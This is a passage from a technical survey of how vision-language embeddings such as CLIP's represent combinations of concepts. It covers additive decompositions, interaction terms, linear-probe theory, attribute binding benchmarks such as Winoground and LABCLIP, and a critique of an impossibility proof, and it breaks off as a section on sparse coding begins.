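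Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, describe what such an approximation leaves out. Any embedding splits in exactly one way into an average, vectors for single concept values, and *interaction terms* for pairs, triples and larger groups of concepts. With two colors and two shapes, the interaction term for the red cube is

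$$
\tfrac14\big[x(\text{red cube})-x(\text{red ball})-x(\text{blue cube})+x(\text{blue ball})\big],
$$

which is (−0.5, 0) in the example. An embedding is additive exactly when all its interaction terms are zero.

### What addition cannot express

Let $a$ and $b$ be two yes-or-no properties with values 1 and 0, and let the embedding be $a\,u+b\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ point in different directions. A linear probe can read $a$, and another can read $b$. But no linear probe can read "exactly one of $a$ and $b$", the exclusive-or. Any linear score $s$ on an additive embedding satisfies

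$$
s(0,0)+s(1,1)=s(1,0)+s(0,1),
$$

so this is the four-point problem again, however many dimensions the embedding has.

The exclusive-or can be written with a product term as $a+b-2ab$, which is 1 when exactly one property holds and 0 otherwise. A non-linear probe can read $a$ and $b$ from the embedding and multiply them. The encoder could also supply the product by adding $ab\,w$ to the embedding, for some vector $w$ outside the plane of $u$ and $v$. A linear probe could then read the exclusive-or, but the embedding would no longer be additive. A linear probe's success on an exclusive-or is therefore evidence against additivity.

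A linear probe can decode concepts from an embedding that is far from additive. For example, an embedding could have 100 coordinates, one for each combination of ten colors and ten shapes, where the coordinate for the combination in the picture is 1 and the rest are 0. A linear probe can read any color, any shape and any exclusive-or of them. Yet the best additive approximation explains only 18% of the variance, because colors and shapes account for 9 independent directions each, out of the 99 in which the embedding varies. A probe trained on this embedding can't learn to handle new combinations. If the training data contain no purple cones, the purple-cone coordinate is always 0 in training, so the data don't determine what weight a color probe should give it.

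Additivity doesn't guarantee decodability either. If $u$ and $v$ are the same vector, the embedding $(a+b)\,u$ is additive, but no probe can distinguish $a$ alone from $b$ alone.

### Captions built from averages

Trager and colleagues introduced this analysis for CLIP's text embeddings and called the averaged vectors "ideal words". They also showed that, if the image embeddings span the whole space, caption embeddings are additive exactly when the concepts are conditionally independent given any image, under the model's own probabilities. The model's log-probability for a caption is a dot product plus terms that don't depend on the caption, so when the probability is a product of a color part and a shape part, the dot product splits into a sum of two, one for each part. Independence is plausible for a picture of a single object but fails for a red cube beside a blue ball, where "red" makes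 "cube" more likely.

Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on two sets of photographs labeled with attribute–object pairs. MIT-States combines 115 adjectives with 245 objects, and UT Zappos combines 16 attributes with 12 types of shoe. The usual zero-shot method compares each photograph with a caption for every pair. They replaced these captions with one averaged vector per attribute and one per object, and also tried CLIP's embeddings of separate captions for each attribute and object. The table gives each method's accuracy.

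| Text vectors | MIT-States: pair | MIT-States: attribute | MIT-States: object | UT Zappos: pair | UT Zappos: attribute | UT Zappos: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption for every pair | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Separate captions | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Averaged vectors | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, 360 averaged vectors did better than 28,175 captions, perhaps because averaging cancels the quirks of single captions. The averaged vectors also beat the separate captions in every column, so the vector that "red" contributes to a sum is not the embedding of a caption about something red. Good accuracy is only modest evidence of additivity, though, because the right label can still get the highest score when the approximation is quite far off.

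Averaging can also remove an unwanted concept. For blond hair and for dark hair, Trager and colleagues averaged CLIP's vectors for prompts describing men and women, which cancels the vector for gender. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 14.9 to 1.6 percentage points, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

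Some of the additive structure comes from shared wording rather than training. Captions that share words, such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a red house", have embeddings that form rough parallelograms even in a text encoder with random weights. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", or for countries and their capitals, the parallelograms appear only after training. Trager and colleagues also measured the approximation error in the random encoder, but the figures are hard to interpret. For UT Zappos they report a mean squared error of 0.10 and an average squared distance between captions of 0.14, but the error of the best additive approximation can't exceed half that distance, or 0.07.

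Idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" are measurably less additive than ordinary phrases. "Green house" is similar, because "house" influences how CLIP's text encoder represents "green". When Trager and colleagues gave an image generator the sum of the averaged vectors for "green" and "house" instead of the encoded phrase, it drew houses painted green.

### Why new combinations favor addition

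Uselis and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They asked what an embedding must look like if linear probes are to work on combinations missing from their training data. Their theorem covers $k$ yes-or-no concepts, with one embedding for each of the $2^k$ combinations and one linear probe per concept, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The permitted training sets are either all those that contain half of the combinations plus one, or all those that consist of one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. The theorem has three conditions:

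- *Divisibility*: the probes leave a region of the space for every combination of answers.
- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set, the probes classify all $2^k$ combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: probes trained on different permitted sets give every picture the same probabilities.

If all three hold, the embedding must be additive, and the shifts for different concepts must be at right angles:

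$$
(u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})=0\quad\text{for }i\neq j.
$$

Additivity alone does not ensure that a linear probe will classify unseen combinations correctly. If a blue cube is at (0, 0), "red" adds (2, 0) and "ball" adds (2, 1), then the red cube is at (2, 0), the blue ball at (2, 1) and the red ball at (4, 1). The score $x_1-2x_2$ separates red from blue perfectly. But if the training data lack the blue ball, gradient descent approaches the widest-margin boundary for the other three objects. This is the line $x_1=1$, halfway between the blue cube and the red cube, and the blue ball lies on its red side. If "ball" added (0, 1) instead, the same boundary would classify all four objects correctly.

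The proof is easiest to follow with the smaller training sets, each built around one combination.

1. Gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. One can scale each probe so that the training examples closest to its boundary score 1 and −1.
2. In each small training set, only one example differs from the others in concept $i$. As the sole member of its class, it must score exactly 1 or −1. Every combination is in this position in some training set, and stability makes the probe the same in all of them. Every picture with the concept therefore scores 1 and every picture without it −1, whatever else it shows.
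3. The probe's weights $w_i$ point along the shortest line from the lone example to the region spanned by the other class. Suppose this line ended at a mixture that included a picture with a different value of concept $j$. Moving along the line would then change probe $j$'s score in one direction. In the training set built around the lone example, the same movement would have to change that score in the opposite direction or not at all. Both changes must therefore be zero, so the line ends at the picture that differs only in concept $i$.
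4. Changing concept $i$ thus always shifts the embedding by the same vector, a multiple of $w_i$, which makes the embedding additive. Since this shift leaves probe $j$'s score unchanged, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are at right angles.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse: under the same training, an additive embedding with shifts at right angles satisfies the conditions.

Divisibility alone limits how many concepts fit into an embedding. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three yes-or-no concepts. In general, $k$ hyperplanes in $d$ dimensions create at most $\sum_{r=0}^{d}\binom{k}{r}$ regions, which is less than $2^k$ whenever $d<k$. If the concepts can occur in every combination, an embedding therefore needs at least one dimension per concept, however many values each concept has.

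If each probe must give the same score to every picture that matches its value, and a single lower score to all others, $k$ concepts with $n$ values each need at least $1+k(n-1)$ dimensions. For ten concepts with 100 values each, this stricter requirement raises the minimum from 10 dimensions to 991.

### How additive real embeddings are

Uselis and colleagues then tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on three datasets: PUG-Animal (computer-drawn animals in various settings), dSprites (simple flat shapes) and MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm). They first kept only the part of the embedding within the span of the linear probes' weights and rescaled it so that all remaining directions had the same variance. From the result, they estimated the concept vectors by averaging and computed $R^2$, the share of variance that sums of these vectors explain. Without the rescaling, a single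 strong concept can dominate $R^2$. In one artificial example, the embedding contained nothing about the second of two concepts, yet $R^2$ was 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after.

The pretrained models had $R^2$ values of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, while the random baselines ranged from 0.12 to 0.42, depending on the dataset. Training makes the embeddings more additive but leaves about half of the variance unexplained. High random baselines are unsurprising because Kutluozen and colleagues found that random encoders preserve much of the structure of simple pictures.

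In pretrained models, the vectors for different concepts are nearly orthogonal, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12. The average is 0.32 in a randomly initialised model. Random directions in 512 dimensions would average about 0.035.

The average similarity between values of the same concept is 0.53 to 0.55, but this figure is hard to compare with the others because subtracting the mean forces the two vectors of a yes-or-no concept to point in opposite directions, which counts as a similarity of 1. The gap between same-concept and different-concept similarity is much smaller on ImageNet-AO, a set of images with adjective–noun captions, where Uselis and colleagues used 80 adjectives and 80 nouns. For CLIP's ViT-L/14, the average was 0.14 between adjectives, 0.10 between nouns and 0.07 between adjectives and nouns.

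To test generalisation, they trained probes on a tenth of the combinations in each dataset and scored them on unseen combinations. Models with higher $R^2$ were more accurate on all three datasets. The correlation persisted when the share of combinations used for training ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where most models were near the maximum.

Part of this correlation may come from the method. The measurement uses the span of the fitted probes, so fitting noise can lower both a probe's accuracy and the $R^2$. The $R^2$ does rise as the probes get more training data. The correlation also appears on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when CLIP's text embeddings replace the fitted probes, which partly answers this objection. A generally better model could still score higher on both measures without one causing the other.

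*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), an earlier study, gives better evidence about causes because the researchers controlled the encoder's training data. They trained image networks from scratch on pictures with two labelled concepts. Accuracy on new combinations improved when the training data included more concept values and more combinations, but not when it only included more pictures of the same combinations. The networks' features distinguished the concepts at moderate diversity but were additive only at high diversity.

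They also proved that, once features are additive, two combinations per concept value can be enough to generalise to the rest. For ten colors and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. Web data cover combinations much more patchily than the most diverse of these training sets. In LAION-400M, many plausible pairs of adjective and noun, such as "melted apple", occur rarely or never. This may be one reason CLIP's embeddings are only partly additive.

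### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the final readout is linear. A non-linear readout can generalise to new combinations even when the embedding is not additive. Suppose that color $a$ and shape $b$ are each 0 or 1, and that the embedding's coordinates are $x_1=a$ and $x_2$, which is 1 if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear probe can read the shape from this embedding, but $|x_1-x_2|$ equals $b$ for all four combinations of color and shape. A readout whose first layer computes $x_1$ and $|x_1-x_2|$ therefore produces an additive code, and linear probes trained on that code for any three combinations can classify the fourth correctly.

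Uselis and colleagues count the non-linear layers of such readers as part of the encoder, so the theorem applies to the output of those layers rather than to the original embedding. A multimodal language model's good performance on new combinations therefore doesn't imply that the image vectors it receives are additive.

Stability is also a demanding condition, because it requires exactly equal probabilities from every permitted training set, and real probes change at least slightly with their data. Without stability, the conclusion can fail even for linear probes that make no mistakes. Embeddings can still move freely on the correct side of each boundary, which can destroy the additive structure. Uselis and colleagues construct examples with perfect linear classification and an additive $R^2$ as low as 0.32. The theorem also covers only the ideal case. It doesn't predict how additive an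 embedding should be if its probes are right on, say, 90% of new combinations, so the link between $R^2$ and accuracy in real models is supported by the measured correlation, not by the theorem.

### What the sums leave out

The unexplained half of the variance must consist of interaction terms in Trager and colleagues' sense, which may or may not be meaningful. It can't come from backgrounds, lighting or other unlabelled differences between pictures, because the versions of PUG-Animal, dSprites and MPI3D that Uselis and colleagues used have only one picture for each combination of labels.

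Some interactions are side effects of how the model processes and stores an image. The shape of a very small object is hard to make out, so the vector for "heart" may be shorter when the object is small. Rescaling an embedding to unit length also creates interactions. Suppose the vector (1, 0, 0) represents a cube, "red" adds 1 to the second coordinate, and "ball" adds 1 to the third. After rescaling, the "red" coordinate is 0.71 for a red cube and 0.58 for a red ball. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) combines concept directions in a flat space tangent to the curved embedding space, instead of adding them in the embedding space itself.

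Other interactions carry information that a sum can't express. Trager and colleagues (2024) show that image embeddings are additive exactly when the log-odds between any two captions are a sum of separate contributions from each concept, provided that the differences between caption embeddings span the space. A green cucumber and a yellow banana are good to eat, but a yellow cucumber is overripe and a green banana is unripe. The choice between the captions "good to eat" and "not good to eat" depends on an exclusive-or of color and kind, so a CLIP model with additive image embeddings would match at least one of the four with the wrong caption.

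Uselis and colleagues found that the variance of the residuals in CLIP and SigLIP2 is spread over many directions, with none dominant. They conclude that the unexplained variance is not structured. That conclusion is too strong, because meaningful interactions can also spread variance over many directions. In the code with one coordinate per combination of color and shape, the residual variance is spread evenly over 81 directions, although every coordinate has a precise meaning. PUG-Animal has 64 backgrounds and 68 characters, whose interactions could fill up to 63 × 67 = 4,221 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in any of these embeddings.

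A more direct test would add interaction terms for pairs of concepts to the sums. On dSprites, one can estimate the term for a given color and shape by averaging over sizes, orientations and positions, then check it on held-out pictures. If such terms predicted much of the residual, a probe that included products of concept readings could use information that a purely additive description misses.

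## Which attribute belongs to which object

A picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a blue cube beside a red sphere. To tell them apart, an embedding has to represent which color belongs to which shape, a task known as binding. If embeddings were only sums of one vector per concept, as in an additive factorisation, the two pictures would get

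$$
u_{red}+u_{cube}+u_{blue}+u_{sphere}\quad\text{and}\quad u_{blue}+u_{cube}+u_{red}+u_{sphere},
$$

which are the same vector. No probe of any kind could distinguish them, because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. The information would be absent, not stored non-linearly. Such a representation is known as a bag of concepts or a bag of words.

An encoder could avoid the collision by using different vectors for concepts on the left and on the right. Let $a$ be 1 if the left object is red and 0 if it is blue, and let $b$ be 1 if the left object is a cube and 0 if it is a sphere. The right object has the other color and shape. The cube is red exactly when $a=b$. This is the four-point problem again, so only a non-linear probe could find the cube's color.

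A linear probe can succeed if the embedding is a sum of one vector per *object*, such as $v_{red\,cube}+v_{blue\,sphere}$. The two pictures then differ by

$$
v_{red\,cube}+v_{blue\,sphere}-v_{blue\,cube}-v_{red\,sphere},
$$

which is four times the interaction term for a red cube. Binding in a sum of objects therefore depends entirely on the part of each object's vector that color and shape vectors leave out.

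### Paraphrases that a linear classifier could not separate

Winoground is a set of 400 test items, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, report that CLIP matches both images and both captions correctly on 9.5% of the items. People score 85.5%, and guessing would give 16.7%. Many items test more than binding. In 38, for example, the decisive detail is small, blurry or otherwise hard to see.

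To find out whether the text encoder was at fault, Diwan and colleagues generated up to 22 variants of each caption, using methods such as substituting synonyms and translating into German and back. For each item, they fitted a linear support vector classifier to separate the variants of one caption from those of the other. This type of classifier uses a hyperplane chosen to leave a wide gap on both sides. They counted an item as separable if the classifier made no mistakes on the captions it was fitted to. For comparison, they repeated the test with random labels. The table gives averages over the layers of each model. LXMERT and UNITER process image and caption together.

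| Model | Separable, real labels | Separable, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 81.3% | 10.9% |
| UNITER | 84.7% | 19.0% |
| CLIP | 3.5% | 0% |

The random labels cast doubt on the test that makes the distinction look missing or non-linear in CLIP. Each item has at most 46 captions, and their vectors have several hundred dimensions. By Cover's counting theorem, a hyperplane should separate the vectors under any labeling, unless some coincide or happen to line up.

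The classifier's settings are a likely reason for the failures. It minimises the sum of half the squared length of its weight vector and a penalty for errors, which Diwan and colleagues weighted by $C=100$. Separating the captions with a gap of width $M$ makes the first term $2/M^2$, while setting all weights to zero gives a penalty of at most 100 per caption, or 4,600 in total. If the gap is narrower than about 0.02, separating the captions gives a larger sum than setting all weights to zero, so the fitted classifier may leave some captions on the wrong side. CLIP's 3.5% may therefore reflect how closely its vectors are spaced.

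Diwan and colleagues also trained a single MLP for all items. Given a variant of one caption, the MLP had to choose which of two captions had the same meaning. With CLIP's vectors, it beat chance by about 10 percentage points on new items, from which Diwan and colleagues infer that CLIP encodes some of the distinctions non-linearly. But this task would require a non-linear probe even with a perfect text encoder, because whether the first or second caption is correct depends on an exclusive-or of the variant's meaning and the order of the two captions.

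Their results suggest that the text encoder isn't the only problem. When they combined each caption's score with those of its variants, so that the choice no longer depended on two nearly identical wordings, CLIP's score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%.

### Binding within each encoder

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, studied the encoders separately from the matching step, using computer-drawn scenes with two objects each. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals, with the left one always blue or covered in grass and the right one always red or made of stone. Because a probe could predict an animal's color from its position in PUG:SPAR, Koishigarina and colleagues built PUG:SPARE, where any of eight colors can appear on either side.

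CLIP first had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colors swapped. A separate linear probe was then trained to predict the color of each kind of object. The cube probe, for instance, was trained on all the training scenes that contained a cube. The test scenes showed two colored objects in combinations that did not appear in the training set.

| Dataset | CLIP chooses the right caption | Linear probe, image | Linear probe, text |
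|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE | 50% | 95% | 100% |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with guessing among all eight colors, which would be right 12% of the time. That baseline is too low, because a probe could do better using only the two colors in a scene, without any information about which object has which. It would be right 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE and 56% on CLEVR, where both objects can have the same color. The probes' accuracies of 95% and 96% are well above even this higher baseline, which shows that the image embedding encodes which color belongs to which object in a linearly decodable form.

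The evidence that CLIP's training put binding information in the embeddings is weaker. Koishigarina and colleagues trained control encoders from scratch to report which colors a CLEVR scene contains, without linking them to objects. Linear probes for binding still scored 66% on these encoders' image embeddings and 85% on their text embeddings. An encoder trained only to list concepts can evidently still keep some information about which ones belong together. For text, only the gap between 85% and 100% is left to be explained by CLIP's training.

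As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes grew from two to ten, probe accuracy stayed above 80% for text but fell from about 90% to about 60% for images. If several objects had the same shape, a probe had to predict all of their colors correctly.

Another test uses a search task from psychology. Each picture shows many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contain a single red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy among up to 35 objects, while caption matching and a CLIP with random weights stayed at chance. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as proof that the embedding is more than a bag of concepts. However, a bag of concepts that included counts could produce the same result. The number of red objects equals the number of cubes without the red sphere and exceeds it by one with the sphere, so a linear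 probe could detect the sphere by subtracting one count from the other. CLIP is poor at exact counting, which makes this explanation doubtful for 35 objects, but the task doesn't rule it out.

Differences in method help explain the contrast with Winoground. Koishigarina and colleagues trained each probe on many scenes built from a few colors and objects, then tested it on new combinations. Diwan and colleagues fitted a new classifier to a few dozen captions at a time, many of them about relations or unusual wording, and required perfect separation under a penalty on the weights. Only the first design measures whether an attribute is linearly decodable. Neither study shows how well a linear probe would recover binding from free-form captions.

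Measuring the similarity between vectors is a weaker test than fitting a probe. *TIE* (2026) compared the final vectors of attribute and object words in CLIP's text encoder and found that standard similarity scores for words that belong together overlap heavily with the scores for words that don't. Attention between the words in the encoder's first layer distinguished the two cases somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.65 in one version of CLIP and 0.62 in another.

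### Repairing the match with one matrix

If both embeddings contain binding but the matching step loses it, a better matching step should recover it. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced CLIP's score $x\cdot y$ with

$$
x\cdot(Ay),
$$

where $A$ is a learned matrix with 768 rows and columns. They call the method LABCLIP. They trained $A$ with CLIP's contrastive loss, adding captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, and left both encoders unchanged. On new combinations, the share of correct choices between the real and the swapped caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR's test split and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE.

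It is easy to see how one matrix can do this. Suppose that for every kind of object $o$ there is an image probe $p_o$ and a text probe $q_o$, each of which gives 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is not. Then

$$
A=\sum_o p_o q_o^{\top}\quad\text{gives}\quad x\cdot(Ay)=\sum_o (p_o\cdot x)(q_o\cdot y),
$$

which is the number of objects that the picture and the caption share. The right caption gets a 2 and the swapped one a 0. In CLIP's own score, the two sets of probes don't line up. The cosine between the fitted weights of image and text probes was only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. After multiplying the text embeddings by $A$, it was 0.75 and 0.65.

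The sum has a separate term for each kind of object, such as "brown cube", so a matrix of this form has no term for a pair that was absent from training. Koishigarina and colleagues' results fit this well. On an older CLEVR benchmark, whose training scenes contain none of the test pairs, such as brown cubes, LABCLIP scored 1.29%. When they reshuffled the same data so that every pair occurred in training, it scored 94.3%. LABCLIP thus recovers binding for pairs seen in training but doesn't learn how colors and shapes combine in general.

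Results on photographs are more modest. On ARO, a benchmark with altered captions, LABCLIP raised accuracy from 63% to 69% for attributes and from 63% to 82% for relations, about the same as a fully retrained CLIP. Some of this gain may come from the captions alone. Image embeddings have a large part in common, and through that part $A$ can lower the score of any oddly worded caption, whatever the picture shows. The swapped captions in CLEVR and PUG:SPARE are as natural as the real ones, so this objection doesn't apply there. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the matrix on the COCO photographs, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46%.

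### Scenes as sums of objects

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) looked for the structure that makes the probes succeed. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it. In some analyses, they did this separately for each position. They then measured how well the sum of two object vectors reproduces the embedding of a scene. The table gives their results for position-specific vectors, using captions for the text rows and PUG:SPARE for the image rows. "Scene found" is how often the real embedding nearest to the sum belongs to the intended scene, and the last column shows how often a linear probe identifies both objects from the sum.

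| Encoder | $R^2$ from concepts | $R^2$ from objects | Scene found | Probe on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, random weights | 0.56 | 0.69 | 42% | 82% |
| Text, CLIP | 0.84 | 0.92 | 97% | 99% |
| Image, random weights | 0.34 | 0.53 | 25% | 90% |
| Image, CLIP | 0.71 | 0.84 | 93% | 98% |

CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes are thus close to sums of object vectors. Concept vectors explain most of the variance, and object vectors raise $R^2$ by 0.08 for text and 0.13 for images. The image result depends on how position is treated. Without accounting for position, concept vectors reach an $R^2$ of only 0.30 and object vectors 0.75. The result extends to three objects, with an $R^2$ of 0.72 on CLEVR, and partly to realistic pictures. Uselis and colleagues used an image generator to make 625 pictures of household objects with different patterns. The sum of object vectors was closest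 to the correct scene 81% of the time among four candidates, one of which had the patterns swapped.

The last column of the table is poor evidence about training, since random encoders score up to 90%. A sum of object vectors contains those vectors, and a linear probe can read them out if their directions differ enough. Even on the original embeddings, a linear probe identified both objects in 71% of the images with a random encoder, against 96% with CLIP. Finding the right scene is a better test, because random encoders score far below trained ones on it.

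Uselis and colleagues also subtracted the concept vectors from CLIP's image embeddings. Recognition of single concepts fell from 94% to 5%, but recognition of objects fell only from 96% to 85%, so object probes rely largely on what remains after that subtraction. Subtracting the object vectors reduced object recognition to about 1%, but this also happened with random weights, because removing each object's average takes away most of what a linear probe can use in any encoder.

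If scenes are sums, one should be able to edit them. To turn a red cube into a green one, Uselis and colleagues computed

$$
x-v_{red\,cube}+v_{green\,cube}
$$

and looked for the nearest real scene. On CLEVR, with CLIP's ViT-B/32, this was the intended scene every time, provided that the two objects in the original picture had no color or shape in common. For a red cube beside a red sphere, or any other pair with a shared concept, the success rate was 38%. With the larger ViT-L/14 it fell from 98% to 10%.

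Uselis and colleagues suspect that objects with a common concept interfere with each other. For example, a second red object may add less redness to the embedding than the first, so subtracting a full red-cube vector would remove too much. Consistent with this, they found that partial edits often work better in scenes where objects share a concept. Additivity is therefore a good approximation only when the objects in a scene share no concepts.

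### From concepts to objects

Even if a scene's embedding is a sum of object vectors, we don't yet know how the encoder makes the vector for a red cube from "red" and "cube". To test whether CLIP follows a simple rule, Uselis and colleagues trained an MLP to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of the colors and shapes of both objects. They trained it on scenes made from some of the objects and tested it on scenes made entirely from others. An MLP trained on red spheres, blue cubes and many other combinations, but not on red cubes, could predict the embedding of a red cube only by learning how colors and shapes combine.

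They then applied linear probes, fitted to real embeddings, to the MLP's predictions. The best results over all network sizes and training shares were:

| Target embedding | Concepts recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, image | 97% | 17% |
| DINOv2, image | 100% | 10% |
| CLIP, text | 100% | 21% |

Methods based on decision trees did worse. The MLP learned what "red" and "cube" contribute separately, but not the interaction between them. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines concepts in a complex way that is specific to each combination. Its image and text encoders would then share no rule for new pairs. This also explains why LABCLIP can repair only pairs it has seen.

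Like reverse predictivity, this test predicts embeddings from concepts, so the MLP's failure is compatible with excellent linear probes. A linear probe needs only enough training examples of each object. The failure may also be partly due to the data, since CLEVR has only 24 kinds of object and PUG:SPARE has 96, which are few examples for learning even a simple rule.

CLIP's training does little to make it learn a shared rule. Most captions in a random batch differ in their concepts, so the batch rarely includes a more informative wrong answer, such as the correct caption with its colors swapped. Uselis and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of encoders on artificial scenes and included swapped objects among the wrong answers. Each scene was a sequence of tokens for up to two objects. The embeddings had 512 dimensions, and the models compared them by cosine similarity, as CLIP does.

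With enough variety in training, these models were almost perfect at recognizing objects they had never seen. They needed to train on about half of the objects when there were 400 possible ones, but about 30% was generally enough when there were 2,500 or more. In the largest setting, with 125,000 objects, accuracy jumped from below the level of a bag of concepts to nearly perfect as the share rose from 30% to 40%. Models trained on pictures of colored squares with colored borders gave similar results, even when the squares overlapped and the pictures were noisy.

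These models follow a rule that a small MLP can learn. Uselis and colleagues found that sums of concept vectors don't describe it, but that adding products does. In one version, the vector for an object is

$$
v_{color,\,shape}=u_{color}+u_{shape}+r_{color}\odot s_{shape},
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. A single coordinate shows how the product helps. Let $r$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let $s$ be 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. A red cube and a blue sphere each contribute 1, for a total of 2. A blue cube and a red sphere each contribute −1, for a total of −2. A linear probe can read the difference at once. The rule also covers new combinations, since a purple cone needs only the factors for "purple" and "cone".

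In the full experiments, the factors could depend on an object's position. A version that multiplies both objects' factors fitted best, especially when there were many possible objects. Among about 500 models, those that generalised better also followed this rule more closely. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the same rule to CLIP and DINOv2, it predicted concepts well but almost no objects.

### The claim that no cosine space can work

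Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that the problem comes from the geometry of CLIP's embedding space. They list conditions for an ideal space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity, and claim to prove that a space which represents basic image content cannot also represent attribute binding, spatial location or negation.

The proof for attributes has two steps. First, a picture of two objects should be as close as possible to each of them and as far as possible from everything else, which puts it at the rescaled sum of their embeddings. Second, giving object $x$ the attribute $a$ moves its embedding towards the text vector for that attribute:

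$$
i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a).
$$

Here $i$ and $t$ are image and text embeddings, $\delta$ is small, and $p$ is the same for both objects in the picture. The embedding of a red cube and a blue sphere then equals that of a blue cube and a red sphere.

The second step assumes what it is meant to prove. If "red" adds the same vector to every object, there are no interaction terms, and binding is impossible by assumption. But Kang and colleagues' conditions require only that a red cube be closer to the text "red" than a blue cube is. Consider vectors whose first four coordinates stand for cube, sphere, red and blue:

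- red cube: (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25)
- blue sphere: (0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.25)
- blue cube: (1, 0, 0, 0.5, −0.25)
- red sphere: (0, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25)

If each single-word text, and the typical image of each shape, has a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere, then after rescaling to length one, these vectors meet all the conditions for basic content and attributes. Yet the two scenes add up to (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), whose cosine is 0.82, so a caption placed at the same point as its scene would match the right picture. The fifth coordinate is a product term, like those in the models that learned to generalise.

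Kang and colleagues simulated deviations from their formula only as random noise, and found that the cosine between scenes with swapped attributes stays close to 1. But their own condition requires only a value below 1, and CLIP's temperature factor can turn even a small difference in cosine into a confident match.

The arguments for location and negation depend on replacing inequalities with a single optimum. For location, Kang and colleagues consider one picture that fits three texts, a second that fits only the first two, and a third that fits only the last. They give every text a fixed weight and a plus or minus sign, so the location parts of the picture embeddings are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The first picture should resemble both others, but its dot products with them are 1 and −1. Changing the third vector to (−0.5, −0.5, 2) keeps its signs and makes both dot products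 1.

For negation, their optimum places "not a chair" exactly opposite "chair". This makes "not a chair" and "not a penguin" only as similar as "chair" and "penguin", although many pictures fit both negations. Adding a direction shared by all negations avoids this. Suppose the chair, penguin and "not" vectors are unit vectors at right angles to each other. If "not a chair" is −0.6 times the chair vector plus 0.8 times the "not" vector, and "not a penguin" is built the same way, each negation has a cosine of −0.6 with its own object, and the two negations have a cosine of 0.64 with each other. This satisfies the stated conditions, although a caption that fits almost every picture may be better represented by a region than by a point.

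Uselis and colleagues trained models that recognise both concepts and objects by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, including objects absent from training. Kang and colleagues' proof would rule this out, so the result is experimental evidence against the proof for attributes. Uselis and colleagues did not test location or negation. Results from CLIP also contradict part of the proof's argument, the claim that swapped scenes have the same embedding. Linear probes find the color of an animal in PUG:SPARE 95% of the time, and LABCLIP helps a great deal by changing only the scoring. Neither would be possible if swapped scenes had the same embedding.

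Kang and colleagues' own remedy replaces the single vector with a table of cosines between every word of the caption and every patch of the image, which a small convolutional network turns into a score. Training this network on COCO photographs raised accuracy from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of fruit and vegetable colors, and from 20.2% to 39.9% on a CLEVR test where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a set of flower photographs fell from 67.7% to 43.7%. The gains show that the patches and words contain useful detail, but they don't rule out that one vector per image could hold it too.

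Comparing words with patches doesn't guarantee correct binding either. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) points out that in a caption about a yellow cylinder and a red cube, the word "red" can match the cylinder's patches. Its method therefore moves each object's word vector towards that object's attribute and away from the other attributes before comparing the words with the patches.

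## Sparse linear features and superposition

The methods described so far require a researcher to choose and label properties in advance. That works for computer-drawn scenes with a few colors and shapes, but nobody has a list of everything CLIP distinguishes in photographs. Dictionary learning searches for linear features without labels. It assumes that every embedding is a sum of a few vectors from a large shared set, much as the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of two object vectors.

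### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding approximates an embedding $x$ by

$$
x\approx Dz.
$$

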